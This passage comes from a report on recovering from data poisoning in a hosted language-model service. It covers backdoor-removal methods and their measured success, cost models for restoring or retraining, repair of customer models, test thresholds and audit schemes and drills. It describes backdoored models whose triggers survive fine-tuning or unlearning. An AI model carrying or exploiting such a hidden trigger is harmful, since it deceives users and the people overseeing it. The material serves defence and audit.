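| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning that keeps the model's internal layers consistent (CROW) | No | 5% | 63% |
| Finding and suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning (BD-VAX) | No | 38% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger, with normal answers | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| Editing the parameters directly (NEEDLE) | Yes | 2% | 5% |

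The results behind these averages vary widely. Fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts nearly eliminated some backdoors, but the code attacks still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time afterwards. The training examples were general instructions, which may be why the repair didn't carry over to programming. CROW reached its 5%, but that model lost 14.8% of its measured capability and gave harmful answers about 20 percentage points more often.

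NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger to find the direction in which it differs. It then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction. This direction overlaps with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing it raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, and protecting the refusal directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. The average loss of capability was under 1%. Backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove and still worked up to 15.5% of the time.

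Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes works better than it did in this comparison. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Later reinforcement learning did not remove what remained of the backdoor. Even a 7% success rate is a serious failure if the attacker can keep trying.

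Staff often don't know a backdoor's trigger, and two studies from 2026 suggest a way to make progress on removing the backdoor without it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with at most 8 billion parameters, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This often weakened other backdoors. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost fully active when the researchers removed other kinds.

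*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove an unknown backdoor from a model. The defender adds a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, adding the new backdoor erased the old one about 56% of the time. In 19 cases, the old trigger instead began to set off the new behaviour. Training the new backdoor away removed almost all the old backdoors that remained, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 detailed runs, but the model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger.

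Huang and colleagues could measure whether their repair worked because they had planted the original backdoor themselves, but a provider that doesn't know the trigger can't. The provider would also be deliberately putting a second backdoor into its own product, and would need to show customers that it had removed it. The method is worth trying on a model that the provider can't retrain, but it isn't a good reason to use that model with hospital patients.

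### Filtering outputs

A filter checks each answer before the customer sees it but doesn't change the model. It works well when the bad output is distinctive, such as one web address or fixed phrase, but badly when it is a subtle preference or a security flaw in otherwise normal code. Some newer methods compare the model's output with that of a clean reference model during generation, but Kim and colleagues point out that these need extra computation for every answer. A provider that has a clean reference model might do better to serve customers from it.

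Filters are most useful as a temporary measure, like OpenAI's change to the system prompt on the Sunday night. If a trigger causes 1,000 bad answers a day and the filter catches 95% of them, 50 still get through.

### Restore, retrain or unlearn?

The invented provider can now compare its main options. It makes these assumptions:

- Each weekly release starts from the previous one and takes 48 hours of training on 1,000 processors, at $2 an hour each.
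- Retraining means repeating the seven updates from the day-0 release with all flagged documents removed. This takes 336 hours and costs $672,000.
- Unlearning starts from the day-49 release and gets 10% of that computation, which is about 34 hours and $67,000.
- Testing a repaired model takes three days. The provider allows five days in total for unlearning.
- Every day on the day-0 release costs $5,000 in lost improvements.

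| | Stay on the day-0 release | Retrain from day 0 | Unlearn from day 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Almost nothing | $672,000 | $67,000 |
| Ready for customers | Day 50 | Day 67 | Day 55 |
| Cost of running the old release | $5,000 a day, indefinitely | $85,000 | $25,000 |
| Improvements lost for good | Seven weeks | Those from the removed documents | Few, if unlearning does no damage |
| Main remaining risk | Poison from before day 0 | Poisoned documents that staff missed | Influence that the method missed |
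| Assumed chance that a working backdoor remains | 1% | 3% | 30% |

Restoring the old release is the right way to start, since it protects customers while staff work on the other repairs. The real choice is between retraining and unlearning. If D is the damage that a surviving backdoor would do, the two cost the same when:

**$757,000 + 0.03 × D = $92,000 + 0.30 × D**

This gives a D of about $2.5 million. Unlearning is better if the likely damage is smaller, and retraining is better if it is larger. The percentages in the last row are guesses, so the provider should try others. If unlearning left a working backdoor only 10% of the time, the threshold would rise to about $9.5 million. The damage could plausibly exceed either figure for a provider whose customers include a bank, a hospital and a government agency.

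The provider might also try unlearning first and retrain only if the model fails the tests. This is sensible if the tests are likely to show when unlearning has failed. Engineers have reproduced one hidden behaviour and can check whether its trigger still works, but the documents may have taught the model other hidden behaviours.

All of this depends on still having the day-0 release. Storing the old releases would cost about $25 a month. If the provider kept releases for only 30 days, it would have to train a new model from scratch. If that took 60 days on the same processors, it would cost $2.88 million, about $2.2 million more than retraining from day 0.

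### Customers' models need their own repair

The clean release on day 67 does not change the 31 customer models built from the poisoned ones. The customers' own training probably has not removed the backdoor either, given how much of it survived clean fine-tuning in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

The most dependable repair is to repeat each customer's fine-tuning on the clean release. This requires the customer's examples and the original training settings, which the provider or the customer must have kept. Some customers will have only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that the service trains instead of changing the whole model. The provider may be able to attach the old adapter to the clean release, but the adapter was trained to work with the poisoned release and may have picked up some of that release's behaviour. Staff should treat the combination as a new model and test it. If a customer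 has lost its examples, the provider can try the kind of direct edit Kim and colleagues tested, since it knows a trigger.

Customers may also have trained other models on an affected release's answers. Removing suspicious answers from that training data may not be enough. For example, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which describes that experiment, attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may not occur when developers train the whole model. Many smaller customers choose LoRA because it is cheap. The provider should ask customers whether they trained anything on its models' answers, and advise them to test those models and, if necessary, retrain them on answers from a clean release.

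The contract should state who pays for repairs. Suppose repeating the fine-tuning costs $500 per model and the customer spends $5,000 testing the result. Free retraining would then cover only about a tenth of the bill. There is a good case for the provider to pay for both, up to an agreed limit, when the fault was in data that customers couldn't inspect. A customer whose own examples were poisoned should pay for its own repair. When the cause is still unclear, the provider could do the work first and settle the bill later, so that a suspect model doesn't stay in use during a dispute over payment.

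### Tests and approvals before the service returns

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, running penetration tests and holding red-team exercises. It also calls for restoring the service in phases, with approval from the organisation's leaders at key stages. CoSAI doesn't say what test results are good enough, so the provider has to decide that, preferably before an incident.

| Condition | Passing result | Who approves |
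|---|---|---|
| The way in is closed | A harmless test document sent by the same route does not reach the training data | Security lead |
| The known attack fails | No success in 300 attempts for each known trigger, including variants the repair team has not seen | A tester outside the repair team |
| No other backdoor is apparent | Staff have investigated every warning from a model scanner and the red team | Security lead |
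| The repair did no damage | Capability falls by no more than 1%, and harmful answers do not increase | Model and safety leads |
| The model behaves normally in use | Expert reviewers have no unanswered objection | Head of product |
| The provider can reverse the change | Engineers have reloaded the day-0 release in a drill within an hour | Duty commander |
| All conditions are met | Signed results for each line above | Head of operations or deputy |

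The number of attempts matters because a weakened backdoor may work only occasionally. If it works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of missing it. With 300 attempts, that chance drops to about 0.2%. As a rule of thumb, if n attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts.

The repair team shouldn't see all the trigger variants in advance. Otherwise it may train the model to ignore only those exact words, so that a slightly different trigger still activates the backdoor. Adversarial training had this effect on some of the sleeper agents.

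The line on expert reviewers comes from the GPT-4o case. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when trial results look good, and plans to let volunteers try some models early. After an incident, an expert's vague unease should be enough to delay a release by a day while someone looks into it, even though it is weak evidence.

The hypothetical provider could send 1% of requests to the repaired model on day 67, 10% on days 68 and 69, and all of them on day 70. Customers with medical or financial uses should move last. This gradual return usually reveals ordinary faults, such as slow answers or broken formatting, but it's unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the attacker may not use the trigger that week.

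### Closer monitoring and signs of failure

CoSAI recommends extra logging and scheduled reviews after recovery but doesn't say how long they should last. The original poison went unnoticed for 49 days, so a first week without problems is weak evidence that the service is clean. The provider could monitor closely for at least another 49 days, from day 70 to day 119. Staff would review complaints and alerts daily for the first two weeks and weekly after that. They would also repeat the trigger tests on every new release, since a later training run could include poisoned documents that the cleanup missed. The provider should keep old checkpoints and evidence until the monitoring period ends.

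Any of these signs suggests that the repair has failed:

- A known trigger works, even once.
- A variant of the trigger works, or the old trigger causes a new kind of strange behaviour, as in 19 of the experiments by Huang and colleagues.
- A customer's repaired model misbehaves in the old way.
- Documents similar to the poisoned ones turn up in new training data or in the index.
- The model refuses fewer harmful requests than before, or a capability score drops without explanation.
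- A new complaint matches one in the original incident record.

A confirmed trigger justifies reloading the day-0 release immediately and reopening the incident. For the other signs, staff should investigate within hours and pause new fine-tuning in the meantime. If the failed repair was unlearning or fine-tuning, they should retrain the model instead of repeating the same method with different settings. If retraining failed, they probably missed some of the poison or started from a checkpoint that wasn't clean, and they need to return to tracing before spending another $672,000.

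## What existing audits and certificates show about incident response

Cloud customers usually lack the information they need to evaluate a provider's safeguards, and an independent audit can supply some of it. BSI makes this argument for its AI catalogue, AIC4. For example, a hospital choosing an AI service can ask for an audit report even though it can't read the provider's playbooks or watch its engineers trace a poisoned document.

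Providers offer two main kinds of evidence, attestations and certificates. An attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether a provider's controls meet stated criteria. The full report normally describes the tests and their results. A certificate is a short document confirming that an organisation passed an assessment, and it is often the only part of the assessment customers see.

### How an attestation works

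Suppose the invented provider wants a C5 attestation. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the criteria, in this case the C5 catalogue.
2. They agree on the scope, meaning the services, locations and suppliers that the report will cover.
3. Managers write a description of the system and its controls, and confirm that it is accurate. One control might be that the duty commander grades every declared incident within 30 minutes.
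4. The auditor tests the controls by interviewing staff, reading documents, watching people work and checking samples. For the grading control, the auditor might take 25 of the year's 80 incident records and compare the times.
5. The auditor lists any exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work as described. If the duty commander took three hours to grade two of the 25 incidents, that is an exception.
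6. The auditor gives an opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that they did so except in certain areas. If the failures are widespread the opinion is adverse, and an auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give one.

Exceptions don't always change the auditor's opinion. The auditor may decide that two late gradings out of 25 are too minor to matter, and a customer who reads only the opinion would not learn of them.

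The auditor tests the controls that managers have described. If the provider's control for poisoning is "engineers delete the documents and block the source", the auditor can confirm that engineers did both, even if seven releases still carry the backdoor. An auditor who understands machine learning would object to the design, but one who doesn't might accept it, because C5's incident criteria don't mention poisoning.

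An audit's scope can also exclude regions or systems that a customer relies on. The 2025 C5 attestation for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, covered eight regions in Europe and one in Singapore, so it did not apply to a model trained in an American region. Customers of an AI service should also check whether the scope includes the training pipeline or only the servers that run the trained model.

### One date or a whole period

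A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. For C5, this period is six to twelve months, according to the German IT company init[]].

centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) is a typical public summary of a Type 1 result. The audit firm ADVANTA examined the German host's description of its controls for one cloud service, and gave an unrestricted (unqualified) attestation in a report dated 12 June 2026. It worked under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. A customer can conclude that centron had suitable controls on paper, incident controls included. The result gives no evidence about how centron's staff handle incidents, because a Type 1 audit doesn't test that.

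Type 1 reports make sense for new services, which have little history to examine. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud to customers in January 2026, and AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* describes a separate C5 report on the suitability of that cloud's design. Providers could also start with a Type 1 attestation in German health care, where these were accepted until the end of June 2025, according to Rödl & Partner.

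The invented provider's model registry illustrates the difference. Its written rule is that every customer model must have a base release on record, but 5 of the 40 entries are blank. A Type 1 auditor reads the rule and finds it well designed. A Type 2 auditor who checks 10 entries at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one blank:

**1 − (35/40 × 34/39 × … × 26/31) ≈ 0.78**

The provider would then learn about the gap from an auditor, months before an engineer needed those entries. This is a good argument for Type 2 audits, provided the description includes the registry among the controls.

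### What each scheme tests

The main schemes differ in what they test about incident response and in how much of the evidence a customer can see.

| Scheme | What the provider gets | What it tests about incident response | Does it address poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Type 1 or Type 2 attestation | Grading, escalation, customer notices, evidence and lessons learned | Not by name |
| AIC4 | Type 1 or Type 2 attestation | Whether risk management covers attacks on AI; C5 covers the procedure | As part of AI-specific attacks |
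| SOC 2 | Type 1 or Type 2 attestation | Evaluating security events, running a response programme and recovering | Not by name |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certificate for three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Planning, assessing events, responding, learning and collecting evidence | Not by name |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate for three years, with yearly surveillance audits | A plan for telling users about incidents | Not in its incident control |
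| HITRUST AI security | Certificate for one or two years | AI threats in playbooks and exercises, AI incident records, logs and alerts | Yes |
| STAR for AI | Entry in a public registry | Answers about the incident controls in the AI Controls Matrix | Yes, in the matrix's data controls |

SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is the scheme American customers request most often. Its criteria are general and the provider chooses its own controls to meet them, so a provider that handles outages and stolen passwords well could get an unqualified Type 2 opinion without any procedure for poisoned data. But a provider can add its poisoning playbook to its system description so that the auditor examines it, and a large customer could ask for this in its contract. SOC 2 also requires managers to disclose significant incidents that resulted from failed controls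 or seriously broke the provider's commitments to customers.

ISO certificates cover a management system, which is the organisation's way of setting policies, assigning responsibilities and correcting problems. Auditors look at samples of real work, but the customer receives a certificate without a list of tests and exceptions. Rödl & Partner, an audit firm, considers a C5 audit deeper than the certification of a management system. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers much more than security. A Cloud Security Alliance article promoting HITRUST's certificate contrasts the wide range of AI risks in the ISO standard with HITRUST's 44 specific security requirements.

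Of these schemes, HITRUST tests readiness for poisoning most directly. Assessors can examine each requirement at five levels: whether the organisation has a policy, has a procedure, has implemented the requirement, measures it, and fixes the problems it finds. A provider can meet many requirements by relying on a supplier's certificate, but not the incident requirement, which an application provider and the AI companies it relies on must each meet themselves. This suits poisoning because each company sees different evidence.

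Two other HITRUST requirements help with recovery and tracing. Providers must back up training datasets, models, system prompts and retrieval data, and must log each prompt and answer with the user account and the model version. But because providers manage the backups under their own policies, the invented provider's 30-day deletion rule could pass, even though it would leave no clean checkpoint on day 49.

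HITRUST certifies only deployed systems, so a developer that publishes a model for others to run can't get the certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, the same as the general HITRUST assessment it belongs to. At one release a week, the invented provider would make about 104 releases during a two-year certificate.

The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in 2025. At its first level, a provider publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix. The second level adds outside assurance, which at launch came from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Customers should check a provider's level in the registry, because a first-level entry doesn't mean that an auditor has examined anything.

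### What the AI Controls Matrix asks auditors to examine

For incidents at cloud service providers, the main checks in the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines are these:

| Control | What the auditor should examine |
|---|---|
| SEF-01, policy | Whether procedures run from the first report to the final review, and whether staff train and hold drills |
| SEF-02, timeliness | Whether expected response times reflect contracts, laws and severity, and which partners could cause delays |
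| SEF-03, response plan | Whether the plan covers critical scenarios, roles and messages, and whether tests led to corrections |
| SEF-04, exercises | Whether there is a schedule, full records, and participants from operations, engineering, security and customer support |
| SEF-05, metrics | Whether staff measure things like average time to detect, and act on the results |
| SEF-06, triage | Whether staff can separate critical events from minor ones, and understand how suppliers do it |
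| SEF-07, response | Whether staff followed the procedures in real incidents, and whether the threat stayed away afterwards |
| SEF-08, breach notices | Whether notices name the affected services, machines and regions, and go out on time |
| SEF-09, records | Whether records are secure, whether staff review them for patterns, and whether the resulting fixes worked |

An auditor who did all of this properly would learn a lot. SEF-04 and SEF-09 require the auditor to follow problems through to their correction, not just check that documents exist. SEF-07 is more demanding, because its guidelines say auditors should confirm that responders contained incidents, eradicated threats and restored services without a recurrence.

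That last check is very hard for a poisoned model. An auditor can see from monitoring records whether an outage came back. But to confirm that the invented provider eradicated the backdoor, the auditor would have to judge whether the day-67 release is clean. The provider's own engineers can't prove that it is, and the guidelines include no method for checking.

The incident controls don't mention poisoning and their suggested exercises cover ordinary cloud failures, so auditors could approve a year of exercises in which nobody discussed a corrupted dataset. The suggested breach notice has the same weakness, because a list of services, machines and regions would not tell the invented provider's customers which releases are affected.

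The model security controls fill some of these gaps. Under MDS-01, auditors review the training pipeline's incident procedures, storage, access, networks and physical protection. They can also test the checksum comparisons in MDS-08 effectively, for instance by picking a failed check from the logs and tracing what staff did next.

MDS-10 covers continuous monitoring, but its guidelines for cloud providers mostly concern the computing resources that hosted models use. A poisoned model uses about as much memory and processing as a clean one, so an alarm on resource use would probably not detect it. Auditors should also check that monitoring data reaches the incident team. The guidelines' one item on poisoning is whether the infrastructure provides good enough data, and they don't explain how to judge that.

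The best instructions on poisoning are elsewhere in the matrix, under data security. DSP-21 requires providers to prevent and continuously detect data poisoning. Under its guidelines, auditors should verify that the provider has documented incident response processes for poisoning threats to its infrastructure, "with clear escalation and remediation paths". They should also check that staff are trained to recognise and respond to poisoning. DSP-23, on data integrity, adds documented procedures for integrity incidents, which would cover accidents such as shifted labels.

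A provider that satisfies DSP-21 therefore can't rely entirely on a generic incident plan. But the auditor checks for documented processes, and nothing in the incident controls prompts the auditor to test them. An auditor who examines only the incident chapter will miss DSP-21. A sensible auditor would take the poisoning procedure from DSP-21 and look for it in the exercises under SEF-04 and the actual incidents under SEF-07.

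The guidelines for LOG-16 appear to contain an editing error. The control requires providers to log and monitor everything their models output, but its guidelines describe clock synchronisation. An auditor who followed them literally would interview staff about time sources, look for drifting clocks and check time server settings, but would never open an output log, which the provider needs to trace poisoned answers to customers. The guidelines for LOG-15, the neighbouring control on inputs, do match their subject. SEF-02 has a smaller error, as it includes a check on the application provider in a document meant for cloud service providers.

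The alliance expects auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the guidelines, and a competent auditor would notice the mistake in LOG-16. A suitable test could come from HITRUST, which asks for the exact output and the model version in each log entry. Errors in a checklist are more dangerous when the auditor is inexperienced or when software marks each item as complete.

### When no incident happened

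A Type 2 audit works best for procedures that staff use often. If they approve 500 changes a year, the auditor can check a sample of them. A poisoning incident may never occur during the audit period, in which case the auditor can't observe anyone using the response procedure.

Under AICPA guidance for SOC 2 reports, if nothing happened to trigger a control, the auditor states in the report that the control did not operate and that the auditor did not test its operating effectiveness. This doesn't count against the provider, and the overall opinion can still be unqualified. In published reports, the statement is typically a note beside the control in the section on tests that no such incident occurred during the period. A customer who skips that section could easily believe that the auditor had seen the procedure work.

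The AI Controls Matrix is less clear about periods without an incident. The SEF-07 guidelines are written for examining real incidents and don't specify what auditors should conclude if there were none, although they do call for an annual test of the response through a discussion exercise or simulation. Similarly, if there were no AI incidents, a HITRUST assessor has no incident records to examine but can still check whether the year's tabletop exercises included AI threats.

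A statement that "no incident occurred" is also less reliable for poisoning than for most events, because poisoning can go unnoticed, whereas staff know when a data centre loses power. Suppose the invented provider's audit period ended on day 30. By then it had unknowingly published four releases trained on the poisoned documents, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. The auditor would correctly find no record of a poisoning incident, and the provider might be sending the report to customers on the day it discovered the poisoning.

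Staff may also have recorded an incident under the wrong name. An auditor can look for such cases by reading complaints, failed changes and ordinary support tickets, and asking whether any of them should have been treated as incidents. The alliance's guidelines already direct auditors to logs of breaches, incidents and failed projects for another control, on data protection by design, and the same search would be useful here. Random sampling can also miss a correctly labelled incident. If one of the provider's 80 incidents involved poisoning and the auditor sampled 25 at random, the chance of missing it would be 69%. An auditor who cares about poisoning should ask specifically for records of poisoning incidents.

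A year without poisoning still leaves plenty to test. Staff use parts of the response procedure in every incident, and others run all the time:

| Part of the response | Can an auditor see it work without a poisoning incident? |
|---|---|
| Recording data sources and base releases | Yes, staff do it for every dataset and model |
| Hash checks and backups | Yes, they run on a schedule |
| Grading, night contacts and deputies | Yes, in outages and other incidents |
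| Customer notices | Partly, but notices about outages need different facts |
| Tracing a bad document to every affected model | Only in an exercise |
| Choosing a clean checkpoint and removing a backdoor | Only in an exercise |

Audits can give good evidence about preparation, moderate evidence about escalation, and very little evidence about tracing and repair. An exercise with measured results would provide some of the missing evidence, but a note that staff "discussed a poisoning scenario" would not.

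If a later audit period included day 49, the auditor would have much better evidence, because they could compare each time in the incident record with the plan. A provider that has had a well-documented incident may be able to prove more about its response than one with no recorded incidents.

### What BSI says about AIC4

BSI says that using its AI catalogue, AIC4, is voluntary and that there is no certification procedure for it. BSI doesn't choose the auditors, take part in the audits or review the reports, and auditors don't notify it that an audit has taken place. BSI's name on a provider's website therefore doesn't mean that the agency has checked the provider.

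Customers must also judge for themselves whether a service is good enough. BSI warns that having a report doesn't mean a service's robustness, reliability or data quality is adequate for a particular use. A report's value depends on the auditor's qualifications and independence, how complete the report is, and what the customer wants to do with the service. The customer bears any remaining risks. BSI adds that it is still an open question how far AI robustness can be audited. AIC4 therefore requires the provider to tell customers in the report what kind of robustness its service has, how far it has ensured it, and where the limits are.

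Audit firms present AIC4 with more confidence than BSI does. KPMG offers to help providers obtain "AIC4 certification", although BSI says no such certification exists. KPMG also writes that an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, whereas BSI says AIC4 could in principle be combined with other comparable catalogues. KPMG's commercial argument is still reasonable. Providers without an AIC4 audit may lose tenders, and the audit gives customers a structured account of risks that a general cloud audit barely covers.

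BSI appears to be standing by its decision not to update its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, though the evidence is indirect. The 2021 version is still the published one. BSI's guidance is inconsistent about updates, because BSI also still promises there to cover reinforcement learning in a future revision.

BSI's recent work suggests that a revision of AIC4 is unlikely. BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), a statement to the German parliament in March, describes the agency's role in developing European standards for AI security. It also welcomes a plan for BSI to write binding rules for technical tests with the Federal Network Agency, which would supervise the AI market. The statement doesn't mention AIC4. BSI has also issued catalogues for particular sectors. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*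 lists one for generative AI in public administration and another for AI in finance. According to iason (2025), a consultancy, the finance catalogue sets standards for the sourcing and integrity of data and links each criterion to the AI Act. A bank may find it more useful than AIC4, which dates from 2021.

### How much weight a customer should give a report

HITRUST argues that certification reduces harm, citing its own figures showing that certified organisations did not report a breach over a two-year period. This is weak evidence about poisoning, because organisations that pay for an assessment may already be more careful than others, and nobody can report a poisoned dataset they haven't discovered.

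The better argument for audits is that auditors find mundane failures, such as a contact list with the phone number of someone who left in March, or lessons from an exercise that staff wrote down but never acted on. Such failures delayed the fictional provider by hours in its drill. An annual audit also gives managers a deadline for fixing them, and an outside auditor can raise an awkward point that a junior engineer might not.

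BSI recommends that customers request new reports regularly, for instance every year, and analyse them in detail. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* similarly advises customers to look for gaps that affect their own use and raise them with the provider. For a hospital worried about poisoning, the most useful things to look up are:

- whether the scope includes training data, stored models and retrieval indexes
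- whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, and when the period ended
- which controls the auditor could not test because nothing had triggered them
- whether any exception involved incident records, backups or access to models
- whether an exercise included poisoning, and what went wrong in it

The hospital should also ask what has changed since the audit period ended. If the latest report is eight months old, the invented provider has published about 35 releases since then. A provider often issues a letter to cover the gap, but its own managers usually write it and no auditor tests it.

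If the report contains an exception, the hospital should ask for proof of the fix. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes a check on whether customers require suppliers to provide evidence that they have resolved an issue. For the blank entries in the invented provider's registry, that evidence could be a current export with all 40 base releases filled in, plus a record of the system rejecting a new model that has no base release listed.

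## Testing whether a provider's procedures would work

Under HITRUST's *Population and Sampling*, an assessor can give a control, such as a poisoning procedure, the full score for implementation even if it wasn't used in the past year, after confirming from records that nothing happened that required it. An auditor who wants to know whether staff could trace and repair a poisoned model therefore has to simulate a poisoning incident.

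### An audit programme for poisoning

The programme below has one row for each stage of the response. Rows marked "published" are based on the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing cloud providers, and the codes refer to controls in its AI Controls Matrix. Rows marked "proposed" contain new tests that aren't in the guidelines, though the guidelines cover some of the same subjects.

| Stage | Question | Evidence to request | Test | Failure | Basis |
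|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Do staff know where training data came from? | Source records, dataset versions, change logs | Look up the origin of 59 random items | Any item with no recorded origin | Published: DSP-20, DSP-23 |
| Detection | Would staff notice corrupted data? | Alert rules, reviewers' decisions | Add marked, harmless documents to a test pipeline | Staff miss them or take too long | Proposed |
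| Grading | Do staff apply the severity levels consistently? | Severity criteria, incident records | Regrade a random sample of incidents | A different grade with no recorded reason | Published: SEF-06, SEF-07 |
| Escalation | Can someone with authority act at night? | Rota, deputies, contact list | Escalation test | Nobody can decide within the plan's time limit | Proposed |
| Notification | Would customers hear in time? | Contracts, templates, past notices | Compare past notices with their deadlines | A late notice, or one that omits what was affected | Published: SEF-08 |
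| Containment | Can staff stop a release and keep the evidence? | Playbook, access rights | Block a release on a test system and copy its files | The release still answers, or evidence is missing | Proposed |
| Tracing | Can staff find everything built from bad data? | Model registry, training logs | Trace test | Any missing model, or a missed time limit | Proposed |
| Recovery | Can staff restore a clean service? | List of retained copies, acceptance tests | Restore test | No copy is old enough, or the service fails its tests | Proposed |
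| Review | Do lessons lead to changes? | Corrective action plans | Follow a sample of actions to completion | An overdue or unverified fix | Published: A&A-06, SEF-09 |

The published rows mostly cover work that leaves records in any ordinary year, but to test the proposed rows, the auditor has to watch staff do the work.

### The trace test

In a trace test, the auditor names a data source and a model in production. Staff then list everything built from the source and everything that went into the model, while the auditor times them.

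Bank supervisors have run similar tests. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began reviewing how well 25 large banks could collect and report data on their own risks. According to the ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018), each bank had to trace two pieces of data from their original source through its systems. In a separate "fire drill", each bank had to report selected figures under time pressure, and its internal auditors or validation staff checked the result. Some banks couldn't supply figures for the whole group quickly, and some subsidiaries missed the deadline. None of the 25 banks had fully implemented the international principles behind the review, which dated from 2013.

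For an AI provider, the test could run like this:

1. The auditor picks a live model from billing records or server logs, not from the model registry. HITRUST warns assessors against samples that can't reveal a failure, such as using the antivirus console to choose which computers to check for antivirus software. A registry has the same flaw, because a model that nobody registered can't be picked from it.
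2. The auditor picks a data source at random from the past year, and reveals both choices only when the clock starts.
3. Staff list the dataset versions, releases, customer models and deployments that depend on the source. They also list the base release and datasets behind the chosen model.
4. The auditor compares the lists with records that staff did not use, such as invoices.

Staff fail if they miss the time limit or leave anything out. Suppose staff find 28 of 31 customer models, as in the invented provider's own drill. An auditor who checks only 10 of the 31 has a 70% chance of noticing:

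**1 − (21 × 20 × 19) / (31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 0.70**

With so few models, the auditor should check them all.

### The restore test

In a restore test, staff rebuild a service from a retained copy and put it through the acceptance tests that a repaired release would have to pass. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, describes one study of ransomware in which organisations with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as those without. Organisations that were able to recover paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for the rest. The review calls that difference somewhat tautological, but the contrast between the two results is a good reason to test recovery as well as checking that copies exist.

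In this drill, the auditor gives staff only an imagined date on which corruption arrived, and they have to work out which saved copy predates it. In an ordinary restore drill, the organiser usually tells them which copy to use. Staff then rebuild the service on an isolated system, using only what the provider has retained. They fail if no copy is old enough, if a missing file or key stops the service from running, if the service fails an acceptance test, or if recovery takes longer than the plan allows.

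The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of cloud providers to verify backup and recovery procedures for model files. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also tells auditors to request the results of rollback tests. A provider could satisfy both requirements by restoring last week's release, even though that copy is the most likely to contain the same poison.

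The auditor should also give staff a copy that ought to fail the acceptance tests, such as one with an altered system prompt or a marked false document in its index. If that copy passes, the other copy's pass means little.

### The escalation test

At 02:40 on a Sunday, the duty engineer receives a simulated alert. A scanner has flagged 60 documents from one website that share an odd phrase, and the next release is due in five hours. The auditor records:

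- when someone acknowledged the alert, and how they graded it
- whom they called, and in what order
- when they reached someone who could withdraw a release
- whether that person had the access to do it

The decision-maker shows how they would withdraw the release but stops before the last step. The test checks whether anyone could make a decision, so a reasoned decision to wait for more evidence also passes.

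At the invented provider, the duty commander may withdraw a release if nobody senior has answered after 30 minutes. One likely failure is that the commander doesn't know this and is still phoning the deputy at minute 50. Another is that nobody can open the plan. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for incident documents that staff can reach during a network outage, so the auditor can ask the engineer to find the plan without using the company network.

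Each test covers only one rota on one night. If on a quarter of nights nobody suitable would answer, a single test has a 75% chance of missing the problem. Four tests on randomly chosen nights reduce that chance to 32%. Only one or two senior people should know about each test in advance, and they shouldn't be on call that night.

### Protecting customers and live services

These tests could themselves cause an incident, so the auditor and provider should agree on safeguards in writing first.

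For the trace test, the auditor uses a read-only account and sees model numbers in place of customers' names. The auditor doesn't need anyone's prompts, answers or training examples. For the restore test, staff use made-up prompts on a separate network and restore a customer's own model only with that customer's written permission. Someone could steal the restored copy, so staff should delete it after the test and log the deletion. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines address the same concern for redundant systems and call for auditors to verify that these don't contribute to poisoning or model theft.

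The simulated alert carries a code that one named person can verify at any hour. Staff treat every alert as real until that person confirms the code, so that they don't dismiss a genuine alert as a drill. Notices to customers and authorities go to a test mailbox. Anyone involved can stop the test, and a real incident ends it immediately.

### What a clean sample proves

For other parts of the programme, the auditor checks a sample of records. If a control fails at rate p, the chance that n randomly chosen records show no failure is:

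**(1 − p)^n**

If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 records is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it is lower if the control fails more often. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

| Records checked, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
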